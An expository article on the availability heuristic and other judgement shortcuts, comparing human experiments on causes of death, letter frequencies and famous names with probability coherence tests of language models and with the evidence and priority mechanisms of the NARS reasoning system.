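# Availability and other human-like shortcuts in machine reasoning

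## What counts as correct judgement, a heuristic and a bias

In the psychology of judgement, availability means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973 as one of several shortcuts people use in place of a harder calculation. Similar shortcuts appear in machines, including some whose designers started from principles of correct reasoning and did not intend to copy human mistakes. Deciding when a shortcut has caused an error, in a person or a machine, requires a standard of correct judgement, and there is more than one.

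Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people whether homicide or diabetes kills more Americans each year. The answer is diabetes. Among the 15 causes of death compared in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), diabetes accounted for 4.1% of deaths in 2023 and homicide for less than 1%. Many people nevertheless pick homicide, as Craig McKenzie recounts in a 2005 chapter of the *Handbook of Cognition*. The usual explanation is that people hear about homicides more often and so recall them more easily. However, *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) found that the general tendency to overestimate dramatic causes of death did not replicate in later data, where people seemed to rely on deaths in their own social circles. In both explanations, people answer from the cases they remember.

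The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) would be in much the same position. Pei Wang designed it to reason when it has too little knowledge, time and memory. In *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, Wang (2025) describes its beliefs as summaries of its past experience and explains that it uses a priority value to select which ones to work on. If most of its input about death had been crime reports and it had to answer soon, those reports would probably supply most of the evidence it used.

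A language model, a system trained to predict text, contains no register of deaths either. Its parameters reflect an enormous body of writing that is skewed. Our World in Data found that homicide's share of the coverage in the *New York Times* was 43 times its share of the deaths. A current model may well get this question right, since the same body of writing includes mortality tables and many textbook accounts of the error. It could also look the figures up with a search tool, as a person could, but otherwise it can draw only on the prompt and what it learned in training.

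### Normative and descriptive models

A normative model states how one ought to reason and serves as the standard of correctness, while a descriptive model states how a person or machine actually reasons. For the homicide question, the normative model is just the right answer and doesn't specify how anyone should reach it. A descriptive model would have to explain how a person reaches an answer, for instance by specifying which cases they recall and how recall turns into an estimate.

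Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, argues for keeping normative models, which set the standard for correct judgement, strictly apart from descriptions of how people judge. A normative model needs its own justification, usually a philosophical or mathematical one. Anyone who instead derives the standard from what people do, assuming that people are rational, will conclude that people are rational and that nothing needs improving. Baron also distinguishes prescriptive models, which are designs for improving judgement, such as decision aids or training. A sensible prescription can differ from the normative model, because a full calculation sometimes takes more time than it is worth.

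These definitions apply to machines as well as people. *Development and necessary norms of reasoning*, for example, defines a normative model as the optimal way for a system to function, given its basic goals. *Rationality-Guided AGI as Cognitive Systems* (Abdel-Fattah, Besold and colleagues, 2012) judges a descriptive model by how closely its behaviour resembles that of humans, and a normative model by how well its behaviour fits the principles its builders assumed. A program that simulates human judgement should therefore make human mistakes, but the same mistakes need explaining in a program designed from norms.

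### Coherence and calibration

Often nobody knows the right answer, or the event has not happened yet. Two other standards then come into play.

A set of probability judgements is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Baron gives the example of someone who puts the probability that X will win a competition at 0.6 and the probability that Y will win it at 0.7. Only one of them can win, so the two numbers should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.3. This error can be seen before the competition takes place. If this person pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if X wins, and 70 cents for a similar ticket on Y, the tickets cost $1.30 together and pay out at most $1, so the buyer loses at least 30 cents whatever happens. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this idea to measure incoherence. They collected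 language models' forecasts of events drawn from stock returns and computed the largest profit that someone betting against those forecasts could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the context could increase it tenfold.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 statements an 80% probability, about 40 of them should turn out to be true. Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so checking it requires the outcomes of many forecasts.

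A reasoner can have either property without the other. A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning, in a town where it rains on half the days, is perfectly coherent and badly calibrated. The reverse case is less obvious. Imagine a system that answers two questions about each of 100 claims, of which 50 are true:

| Claims | Probability given to "it is true" | Probability given to "it is false" | Sum | Number actually true |
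|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 40 |
| Other 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10 |

Every number in the table is calibrated. The system's statements were correct 80% of the time when it gave 0.8 and 20% of the time when it gave 0.2. Of the 100 claims it called false with probability 0.5, half were false. Yet its two answers contradict each other on every claim. Li, He and Li (2026) therefore warn in *Beyond Calibration* that good calibration on one form of a question does not show that answers agree across forms.

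Measurements of current models show a similar separation. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven language models short sets of records, such as the track record of a news source, and asked related questions in separate calls: how likely a claim is, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. The rules of probability tie these answers together. If the source is careful with probability 0.7, and the claim has probability 0.9 in that case and 0.4 otherwise, then the claim's overall probability must be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure implied by its own other answers, and separately with the true probability, which was known exactly for every item. (This is accuracy item by item, a stricter test than calibration.)

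The results are in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent, with an average gap of 0.08 between its direct and implied answers, but its direct answers missed the truth by 0.34. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent, with gaps of 0.26, but Gemini's error against the truth was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41. Within every model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, partly because at least one answer must be wrong when two answers to the same question disagree. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning of error when nobody knows the truth, though coherence is much weaker evidence that an answer is accurate.

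### Heuristics, biases and base rates

A heuristic is a simple procedure that replaces a harder calculation and often, but not always, gives a good answer. Availability qualifies because, as McKenzie notes, it is usually easier to think of instances of a large class than of a small one. Someone who judges whether a country has more dentists or more astronauts by how many of each they can recall meeting will get it right. The heuristic can mislead when something other than class size, such as fame or drama, makes instances easy to recall. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018), a survey of how people interpret the rules that machine-learning programs produce, states that the availability heuristic is not itself a bias but may lead to biased judgements when availability is not a valid cue.

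A bias is a systematic departure of judgements from a stated standard, as opposed to random error. For example, the United States recorded 94,445 diabetes deaths in 2024, according to KFF's *Diabetes Deaths and Death Rates per 100,000 Population by Sex*. If half of a group guessed 60,000 and the other half 130,000, every guess would be far off, but the errors would nearly cancel and the group would show almost no bias. If everyone guessed about 40,000, the average would also be about 40,000, and the group would show a bias towards underestimating.

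The same distinction applies to machines, and Potash tested it by asking some of the questions in three different wordings. GLM's internal gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps varied just as much, but around values other than zero. The persistent part of the incoherence was 0.28 log-odds for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, though GLM's figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gemini's persistent gaps were in different directions on different items and leaned only slightly one way overall, so applying a single correction to all its answers would help little.

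The definition includes the words "stated standard" because calling a judgement biased is not very informative unless one also says what it departs from. *A table of biases*, a teaching aid for a course on judgement and decision making, pairs each bias with the normative model it violates. It lists availability as the explanation for two of them. For judgements about causes of death, the standard is the right answer. For the fault tree effect, in which people shown a list of possible faults give too little probability to the faults left off it, the standard is the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up. So one heuristic can produce departures from two different standards.

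Base rates show how much that addition can matter. A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population, before one looks at the particular case. Answering the homicide question only requires comparing two base rates. In other problems the base rate is one of several pieces of information to combine, as in Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem, which McKenzie reviews. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identified the cab as Blue, and a court found that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

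Out of 100 such accidents, about 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Blue. That makes 29 reports of a Blue cab, of which 12 are correct, or 41%. People's median answer was 80%, which is the witness's reliability with the base rate left out.

This is a large bias by the 41% standard. But the calculation assumes that the witness makes mistakes on the street at the same rate as in the court's test, where the two colours were equally common. Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that if the witness knew Blue cabs were rare and allowed for this so as to be right as often as possible, the correct answer would be 82%. The choice of population is also debatable, since the proportion of Blue cabs in the city may be quite different from the proportion on the road at night.

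### A system's design standard and its behaviour

Designers can follow a normative model faithfully and still build a system whose answers violate a norm. Sometimes the system falls short of the standard they chose. In other cases it meets that standard, or at least does not clearly fail it, but violates a different one.

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, illustrates the second possibility. Its developer describes it as trained for calibrated decisions. Li and colleagues gave it 160 items, each of which fell under exactly one of three labels, and asked about the labels one at a time. The three probabilities should have summed to 1, but their average sum was 1.14. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation also differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what chance variation between repeated calls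 would produce. This is a bias when measured against coherence, but it does not show that Jev is badly calibrated, and the developer acknowledges that answers to separate questions need not be consistent with each other.

Three kinds of machine matter most for availability, and their design standards differ.

Samplers are systems that approximate probability theory by drawing a limited number of cases and counting or averaging them. Probability theory is their own standard, and they fall short of it because their samples are limited. If an event has a true probability of 5%, a sampler that draws ten independent cases will find no instance of it about 60% of the time, and will then estimate its probability as zero. Potash describes a related system, the Predictor that the research organisation LawZero is developing, which can answer a question by averaging over a sample of possible explanations.

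NARS has a different standard. *NAL Specification*, the reference document for its logic, presents the system as an attempt at a normative model of general intelligence, and expressly not as a descriptive model of human intelligence. The norm is what Abdel-Fattah and colleagues call relative rationality, which counts a solution as rational if it is the best the system can get with its current knowledge and resources. NARS can satisfy that norm and still give an answer that is wrong according to probability theory or the death statistics.

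Philosophers disagree about whether limited resources should soften the standard in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation of how long it would take to check that a set of beliefs is consistent. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations of true and false to check, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The entry calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) Some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for a finite reasoner, while others keep the standard and ask finite reasoners to come as close to it as they can.

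Language models have the loosest connection to any norm of judgement. Developers first train them to predict text, then to follow instructions and give useful answers. The first stage rewards matching what people write, and a model can meet that standard while reproducing any distortions in the writing. Availability also has to be redefined for language models, since nothing literally comes to mind. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) used frequency in the training data as the counterpart, and hypothesised that a code-writing model would solve a related but more common problem instead of the one requested.

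It is not obvious which number should count as a language model's judgement. Li and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on the same items as Jev and obtained its probabilities in two ways. One was to use the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. Measured this way, its probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should add up to 1, were off by 0.293 on average, and it rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities instead, the average error was 0.122.

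## How availability works in human judgement

Someone estimating the divorce rate in their town cannot check every marriage, but can think of couples they know who have divorced. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often answer such questions by how easily examples come to mind.

When people are asked how common or probable something is, they start to search memory for instances or try to construct some. They may find many quickly or a few slowly, and they turn this impression into an estimate, which is higher the easier the search was.

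People can apparently judge how many examples of something they could recall when they have barely begun recalling them. In one experiment, 28 people had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. For other categories, they spent the two minutes naming them. Across 16 categories, the average guess and the average number named had a correlation of 0.93.

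One-off events are harder to judge because there is no obvious class of instances to search. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a clinician wondering whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The relevant figure is the share of similar patients who have attempted it. But patients who attempted suicide are more memorable, so the clinician may think of them first, notice that nearly all were severely depressed, and conclude that this patient is in great danger. The many depressed patients who never attempted suicide don't come to mind. When no past case seems relevant, people may imagine a story that leads to the event, and judge it likely if a convincing story comes easily.

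Repetition strengthens memory, so judging frequency by ease of recall usually works. It fails when something other than frequency makes recall easy. Besides fame and drama, recency can have this effect. For example, many people feel that an accident is more likely just after passing an overturned car. Associations between ideas also help recall, so people who have seen a list of word pairs overestimate how often "fork" appeared with "knife" compared with "head". The way memory is indexed also affects ease of recall, as in the best-known experiment on availability.

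### Letters and famous names

People can think of words that begin with K much more easily than words with K in third place, although typical English text contains about twice as many of the second kind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often in the first or third position. All five are more common in the third, counting only words of three letters or more. However, 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters, while 47 chose the third for most. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In a version where each person judged a single letter, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

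This experiment did not measure how easily participants could recall either kind of word, but the famous-names experiment did measure recall. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people wrote down all the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Judgements followed recall rather than the true count, although the two measurements came from different people.

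A large difference in recall does not always produce a large error in judged frequency. In another experiment in the series, participants heard pairs of personality traits, some related ("selfish" and "greedy") and some unrelated ("clumsy" and "mature"). Given the first trait, people recalled the second for 41% of the related pairs and 19% of the unrelated ones. Yet a separate group judged how often each pair had occurred with general accuracy and only a slight bias towards the related pairs.

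### Judged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to compare 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. For each pair, participants chose the more likely cause and estimated how many times more likely it was. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed about 25 times as many people as stroke.

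Ratios do not show which of the two causes people have misjudged, so the researchers asked another 74 people to estimate annual numbers of deaths. As a reference point, they told about half of them that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The table gives some of the average estimates (geometric means) from that half, and the number of deaths from each cause that the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported in 184 days of issues.

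| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths per year | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The students in this study underestimated homicide, although people often cite the study as showing that the public exaggerates it. They put homicide at less than half its true number and diabetes at about a twentieth, so their estimates made homicide four times as common as diabetes when it was really half as common.

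Lichtenstein and colleagues separated two patterns in the errors. The first was compression, in which people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The second was the error that remained after allowing for compression. People gave higher estimates for accidents, floods, tornadoes, pregnancy and cancer than for other causes of similar frequency, and lower estimates for diabetes, asthma, tuberculosis and heart disease. This second error was larger for causes that the newspaper reported more often, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups who estimated numbers.

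These correlations are consistent with availability but do not rule out other explanations, because the researchers did not measure how easily people recalled cases. People may have recalled cases in proportion to how often newspapers reported them, or they may have recalled dramatic cases more readily than dull ones they had met just as often. The students were also young, and probably knew more people who had died in car crashes than of strokes. Pachur, whose later data did not show the general overestimation of dramatic causes, considers personal acquaintance the more important source. A machine can likewise give a distorted estimate either because its input was distorted or because it retrieves some parts of a balanced record more readily than others.

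Warnings did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 people that publicity and memorability distort such estimates and asked them to avoid the distortion, but this group did no better than 22 people who received no warning. In a second attempt, participants saw earlier groups' wrong answers and tried to improve on them. Those who also read an explanation of the bias, with examples, moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not.

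### Ease of recall and the amount recalled

The famous-names result has two possible explanations. People may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily, or they may have recalled more of them and judged by the names recalled. Tversky and Kahneman's theory concerns ease, but in their experiments easier searches also tended to produce more instances. The psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that the second explanation would make availability rather trivial, since people always judge from what comes to mind.

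Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge by how much they recall or by how easily they recall it. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Some had to describe six occasions, which pretests had shown to be easy, and others twelve, which was hard. The participants then rated how assertive they were. Recalling twelve examples of assertive behaviour rather than six should make them feel more assertive if they judge by amount, but less assertive if they judge by ease.

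Ease of recall affected the women's self-ratings more than the number of examples did. Women who described six occasions when they had been assertive rated their assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10, while those who described twelve rated it at 5.2. The pattern reversed for unassertive behaviour, with ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. With so few participants, the pattern fell just short of statistical significance (p of about 0.07), but it appeared again, with smaller differences, among 158 students. The researchers also checked whether people asked for twelve examples had padded their lists with weak ones, and found that the last two examples on the long lists were at least as clear as the last two on the short lists.

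In the third experiment, 78 women did the same task while listening to meditation music. The experimenters told some of them that the music helped people recall assertive behaviour, and others that it helped people recall unassertive behaviour. Some women who easily recalled six examples could therefore attribute the ease to music that was supposed to help, and some who struggled to recall twelve could attribute the difficulty to music that was supposed to help with the opposite kind of memory. Among these women, self-rated assertiveness was higher after twelve assertive examples (4.8) than after six (3.9), as expected if they were judging by the content of what they recalled. Among women whose ease or difficulty the music could not explain, it was higher after six (5.6) than after twelve (4.5), as in the earlier experiments. People therefore seem to treat ease of recall as evidence, but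 disregard it when they believe it has an irrelevant cause.

*The availability heuristic revisited* reports a similar experiment in which 28 students estimated frequencies instead of rating their own character. Their estimates were lowest when they believed that something irrelevant was helping them recall, and highest when they believed that something was hindering them. The sample is small, but a theory based on how easy recall feels predicts this result.

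For a machine, the two explanations describe different mechanisms. A program that retrieves some cases and counts them, without measuring ease, will be biased whenever those cases are unrepresentative. Taylor might have called this bias trivial, but the program's estimates would still be wrong. To judge by ease, a program would have to record how difficult the search was, such as how long it took or how many attempts failed, and use that in its estimate. A famous-names test could not distinguish these programs, but asking for either six or twelve examples might. The counting program should give a higher estimate after twelve, while the program that relies on ease should give a lower one if the last few were hard to find. A language model complicates this test because the examples it writes stay in its context, so asking for twelve also gives it more content to read.

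### Attribute substitution and the other classic heuristics

In an article based on his Nobel lecture of December 2002, Kahneman drew on attribute substitution, a more general account of heuristics that he had developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick. In this account, a person faced with a question about a property that is hard to assess (the target attribute) instead assesses a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). They express the result on the scale of the original question, often without noticing the switch. In availability, the target attribute is frequency and the heuristic attribute is ease of recall. A more deliberate check can catch the substitution, but often it does not.

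Visual judgements of distance follow the same pattern. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) notes that people judge how far away a hill is partly by how sharply they see it. Sharpness is a reasonable guide, since distant objects look hazier, but it makes hills seem too close on clear days and too far on misty ones. People are generally unaware of using this cue and cannot stop the impression from forming, though a walker can learn to allow for it when planning a climb.

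Representativeness, the second classic heuristic, means judging the probability that something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. It fits attribute substitution well, with similarity standing in for probability. Tversky and Kahneman showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. One group was told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another was told the reverse. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities that each sketch described an engineer. For a sketch written to give no clue to the person's profession, both gave about 50%, although without any sketch they correctly answered 70% and 30%. Anchoring, the third heuristic, means starting from some available number and adjusting it, usually too little. Lichtenstein's participants showed signs of it. Those told that motor accidents killed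 50,000 people a year gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death than those told that electrocution killed 1,000. Anchoring fits the substitution account less well, because the anchor is a value on the same scale as the answer, not a different property.

### Gigerenzer's objections and the reply

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer became the best-known critic of this research. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that most of the supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory, and that researchers had relied on a very narrow view of what is correct. Some statisticians apply probability only to the long-run frequency of repeatable events. For them, the probability that one particular person is an engineer has no meaning, so no answer to that question can be a mistake. Gigerenzer also argued that the errors could disappear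 when the experimenter asked about frequencies instead of single cases, and that the heuristics were so loosely defined that they could explain almost any result after the fact.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that the first objection missed most of their work. Of the twelve biases in their widely read 1974 article, only two involved probabilities of single events. This answer is convincing for availability, whose classic experiments asked about things that anyone can count, such as the men and women on a list. (Whether the objection succeeds elsewhere, as in the well-known problem about a bank teller named Linda, is a separate dispute.)

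Availability can cause errors in judgements of frequency. In one study, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text have N as the sixth letter, and how many end in "ing". Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has N as its sixth letter, so the second number cannot be larger. Yet the median estimate for "ing" words was nearly three times higher, presumably because they are far easier to think of.

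Kahneman and Tversky accepted that asking about frequencies sometimes helps, and said they had discovered this themselves. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When people instead estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% made this mistake, and reversing the order of the questions cut this to 11%. Kahneman and Tversky explained that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. If so, the improvement should largely vanish when different people answer each question, and in a later experiment it did. Researchers testing language models also choose between putting both questions in one prompt, where the model can connect them, and using separate calls, where it can't.

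Both sides were partly right about instability. An error that appears in one format but not another is still an error, just as an optical illusion is still an illusion even if drawing a frame around the figure removes it. But anyone who claims that people "ignore" some kind of information needs to specify the conditions under which they do. Kahneman and Tversky later concluded from the evidence that people generally give base rates too little weight, a milder claim than the "little or no regard" of their 1973 report.

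The charge of vagueness is harder to dismiss. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a heuristic needs no definition in advance if experimenters can measure it. For representativeness, they had asked one group to rank occupations by how well a person fitted the stereotype of each and another group to rank them by probability, and the rankings were nearly identical. The famous-names experiment also meets this standard, since it measured recall separately, but the letter experiment does not.

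### Repeating the letter study

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, noted that almost every cognitive psychology textbook cited the letter result, but they could find only one published attempt to repeat it, a one-page article from 1991. They also discussed an earlier criticism of the choice of letters. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in the first position than in the third, but the original study used five of the exceptions. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common in the first position would have given the same wrong answers without trying to recall any words.

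Their own experiments were in German and compared the first letter position in a word with the second. They first measured availability in two ways. In one test, 131 students had ten seconds to write down as many words as they could with a given letter in a given position. In the other, 20 students said one such word as fast as possible. Both tests confirmed that words are generally easier to find by their first letter than by their second. If people judged by the number of words they could find, they would have estimated the first-position share at about 60% on average, and if they judged by speed, at about 63%. Neither measure predicted that the second position would seem more common for any of the 13 letters.

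Across the three studies, the judgements did not follow these predictions. Estimates rose and fell with the true proportions, but stayed closer to 50%. In the clearest test, 390 students in Munich each judged one letter. They gave C, R, N and L, which are all more common in second place in German, a first-position share of no more than 50%. This overall pattern largely held even when 77 students first listed words with some of the letters in each position, which should have encouraged them to judge by recall.

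These studies used a different language, different letters and a different position, so the original finding may still hold for K, L, N, R and V in English. But it is no longer evidence that people generally judge how common letters are by how easily they think of words. Sedlmeier and colleagues concluded that people keep a rough record of letter frequencies as they read, and that their estimates are a compressed version of that record.

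Lichtenstein's participants compressed their estimates of deaths in a similar way. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including anchoring on a middling value and availability itself, since people tend to recall similar numbers of items from large and small categories. Compressed estimates, from a person or a machine, are therefore not enough to identify the process that produced them. Showing that availability is at work requires a case like the famous names, where the less common class is easier to recall and the estimates follow recall.

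## How a reasoner built on explicit norms comes to show availability

Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources, and describes a program, NARS, built on that definition. Psychologists have to infer how people search their memories, but NARS searches its memory by rules that Wang wrote down, so researchers can trace an estimate from the stored evidence to the final number and see where a skew enters.

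### Too little knowledge, memory and time

Programmers usually choose problems small enough that a computer's limits don't matter, but Wang designed NARS for situations in which they do. NARS is finite, meaning that its memory and processing capacity are fixed. It is open, so a user can tell it or ask it anything its formal language can express, including statements that contradict earlier ones and questions it cannot yet answer. It also works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and it can spend only limited time on each.

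NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, has no axioms about the world because later evidence might contradict any statement. It starts with rules of inference but no knowledge of any subject. It learns everything else from experience, which is a stream of sentences such as "a swan is a bird".

NARS is a normative model that describes how a person or a computer should reason with too little knowledge and time. Wang did not try to reproduce psychological data but, because people reason under the same limits, expected NARS to come closer to human reasoning than classical logic or Bayesian probability theory does, and to make "intelligent" mistakes. Wang knew Tversky and Kahneman's work and discussed it in the dissertation, so this was not a blind prediction.

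### Frequency, confidence and expectation

NARS gives each belief numbers that summarise the evidence for it. Wang writes w+ for the amount of positive evidence and w for the total. For the statement "crows are black", a black crow adds 1 to both, and a crow of any other colour adds 1 to w only. Shared properties also count as evidence, so if sports and chess are both competitions, that is some evidence that chess is a sport.

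The frequency of a statement is the positive share of its evidence:

f = w+ / w

If 95 of 100 observed crows were black, f is 0.95. However, as Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, points out, one black crow and 10,000 black crows both give a frequency of 1, although a single white crow would change the first figure far more than the second. NARS therefore needs another number, the confidence:

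c = w / (w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, usually 1. One crow gives a confidence of 0.5, ten crows give 0.91 and 10,000 give 0.9999. Confidence gets closer to 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, so new evidence can always change the belief.

The constant k stands for the amount of new evidence that will arrive in the near future, and confidence, c, is the share of the total that present evidence will then make up. Confidence also limits how far the frequency can move in that time, since the highest and lowest values it can reach always differ by 1 − c. Suppose nine of ten crows were black and k is 1. If the next crow is black, the frequency will rise to 10/11, or 0.91, and if it isn't, the frequency will fall to 9/11, or 0.82.

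Confidence in NARS differs from a statistician's confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true proportion in, say, 95% of samples. A more confident judgement in NARS is only harder for new evidence to change. Wang warns that it is not "truer" or "more accurate".

When NARS has to choose between statements or bet on one, it combines the two numbers into an expectation:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2

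With no evidence, the expectation e is 0.5. As evidence accumulates, e approaches the frequency f. After a single black crow, f is 1 and the confidence c is 0.5, so e is 0.75, a cautious estimate of the chance that the next crow will be black too. The formula compresses estimates towards 50%, much as Sedlmeier's participants did.

The choice of k affects how cautious the system is. Suppose one option has succeeded in two trials out of two, and another in five out of six. With k = 1 their expectations are 0.83 and 0.79, so NARS picks the first. With k = 10 they are 0.58 and 0.63, so it picks the second. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and argues that no value of it is best in general. Two copies of NARS with different values of k could therefore follow the same norm, have the same evidence and choose differently.

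### Adding evidence together

When NARS has two separate bodies of evidence about the same statement, it combines them by adding the amounts, an operation Wang calls revision. Suppose one report covers ten crows, nine of them black, and another covers four different crows, three of them black. With k = 1, the first report has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91, and the second has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. Together they cover fourteen crows, twelve of them black, which gives a frequency of 0.86 and a confidence of 0.93. The new frequency lies between the old ones, closer to the one with more evidence, and the new confidence is higher than either.

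The rule works only if the two reports do not cover the same crows. To check this, NARS gives every input a serial number and attaches to each conclusion a list of the inputs behind it. A complete list could grow without limit, so NARS cuts it off at a fixed length. If two judgements have a number in common, NARS does not add them together, and if it must choose between them, it takes the one with the higher confidence. If the common source is too far back to be on both lists, NARS may miss it and count the same evidence twice. Wang compares this to the way people remember the sources of their recent opinions but soon forget those of older ones.

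Repeated reports are a harder problem. If two users each typed in a summary of the same ten crows, the summaries would have different serial numbers, so NARS would treat them as evidence about twenty crows. Its confidence would rise from 0.91 to 0.95 even though nobody had seen any more crows. Someone who reads about one homicide in several newspapers could similarly count it more than once.

### Which beliefs NARS uses

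The formulas for evidence specify what follows from given beliefs. Availability arises in the control mechanism, another part of the program, which selects the beliefs NARS uses and when it uses them.

NARS keeps its concepts, tasks and beliefs in containers that Wang calls bags. Each bag has a fixed capacity, and each item in it has a priority between 0 and 1. NARS draws items at random, with probability proportional to priority, so an item with priority 0.8 is twice as likely to be drawn as one with 0.4. At each step it draws a concept, then a task (such as a question) filed under that concept, and then a belief that shares a term with the task. If a rule allows, it combines the task and the belief and stores any conclusion. It then adjusts the priorities and returns the items to their bags.

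A step takes about the same time no matter how many beliefs are in memory. In the 1995 version, which had room for 25 concepts, a step took about a fiftieth of a second. An exhaustive search would take longer as the memory grew.

A new belief enters its bag with the highest possible priority, which then decays at a rate that depends on a second number, durability. A belief with priority 0.8 and durability 0.5 drops to 0.4 after a set time and to 0.2 after twice that time. Each time NARS uses a belief, it raises the belief's priority by an amount that depends on how good the result was. A belief that has often led to good answers therefore becomes easier to retrieve. Durability also rises with use, so beliefs that have been in memory for a long time fade more slowly. When a bag is full and a new item arrives, NARS deletes the item with the lowest priority.

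Users can influence priorities without supplying facts. Asking a question draws processing towards the concepts in it, and asking again can draw more. Wang suggests that a good way to teach NARS is to ask it the right question at the right time.

One of Wang's test runs shows the benefit of favouring some beliefs over others. A user told NARS that dogs bark, that dogs are animals, that animals are things and that pizza is a thing. When asked whether pizza barks, NARS answered yes, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.27, because pizza and dogs are both things. The inference is valid given how little information NARS had. But almost nothing useful follows from a dog being a thing, so Wang expects a more experienced system to give that belief a low priority and seldom reach such conclusions.

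NARS also has no fixed point at which it stops working on a question. It reports an answer as soon as it finds one and reports another if it later finds a better one. If more urgent tasks take up its processing time, NARS may drop a question before using all the relevant evidence, or before finding any answer.

### A recorded run with birds and swimmers

Another run in the dissertation includes an answer based on part of the evidence. The user told NARS that swans, doves and penguins are birds, that swans and penguins are swimmers, and that doves are not, giving each statement a confidence of 0.8. The user then asked whether a swimmer is a bird and whether a bird is a swimmer. NARS gave these answers:

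| Inference steps since the questions | Question | Frequency | Confidence | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | Is a swimmer a bird? | 1.00 | 0.39 | One of two relevant kinds |
| 85 | Is a bird a swimmer? | 0.67 | 0.66 | All three kinds |
| 120 | Is a swimmer a bird? | 1.00 | 0.56 | Both relevant kinds |
| 124 | Is a bird a swimmer? | 0.67 | 0.66 | All three kinds |

(The last line repeats an earlier answer because NARS had filed the question under both "bird" and "swimmer" and worked on the two copies separately.)

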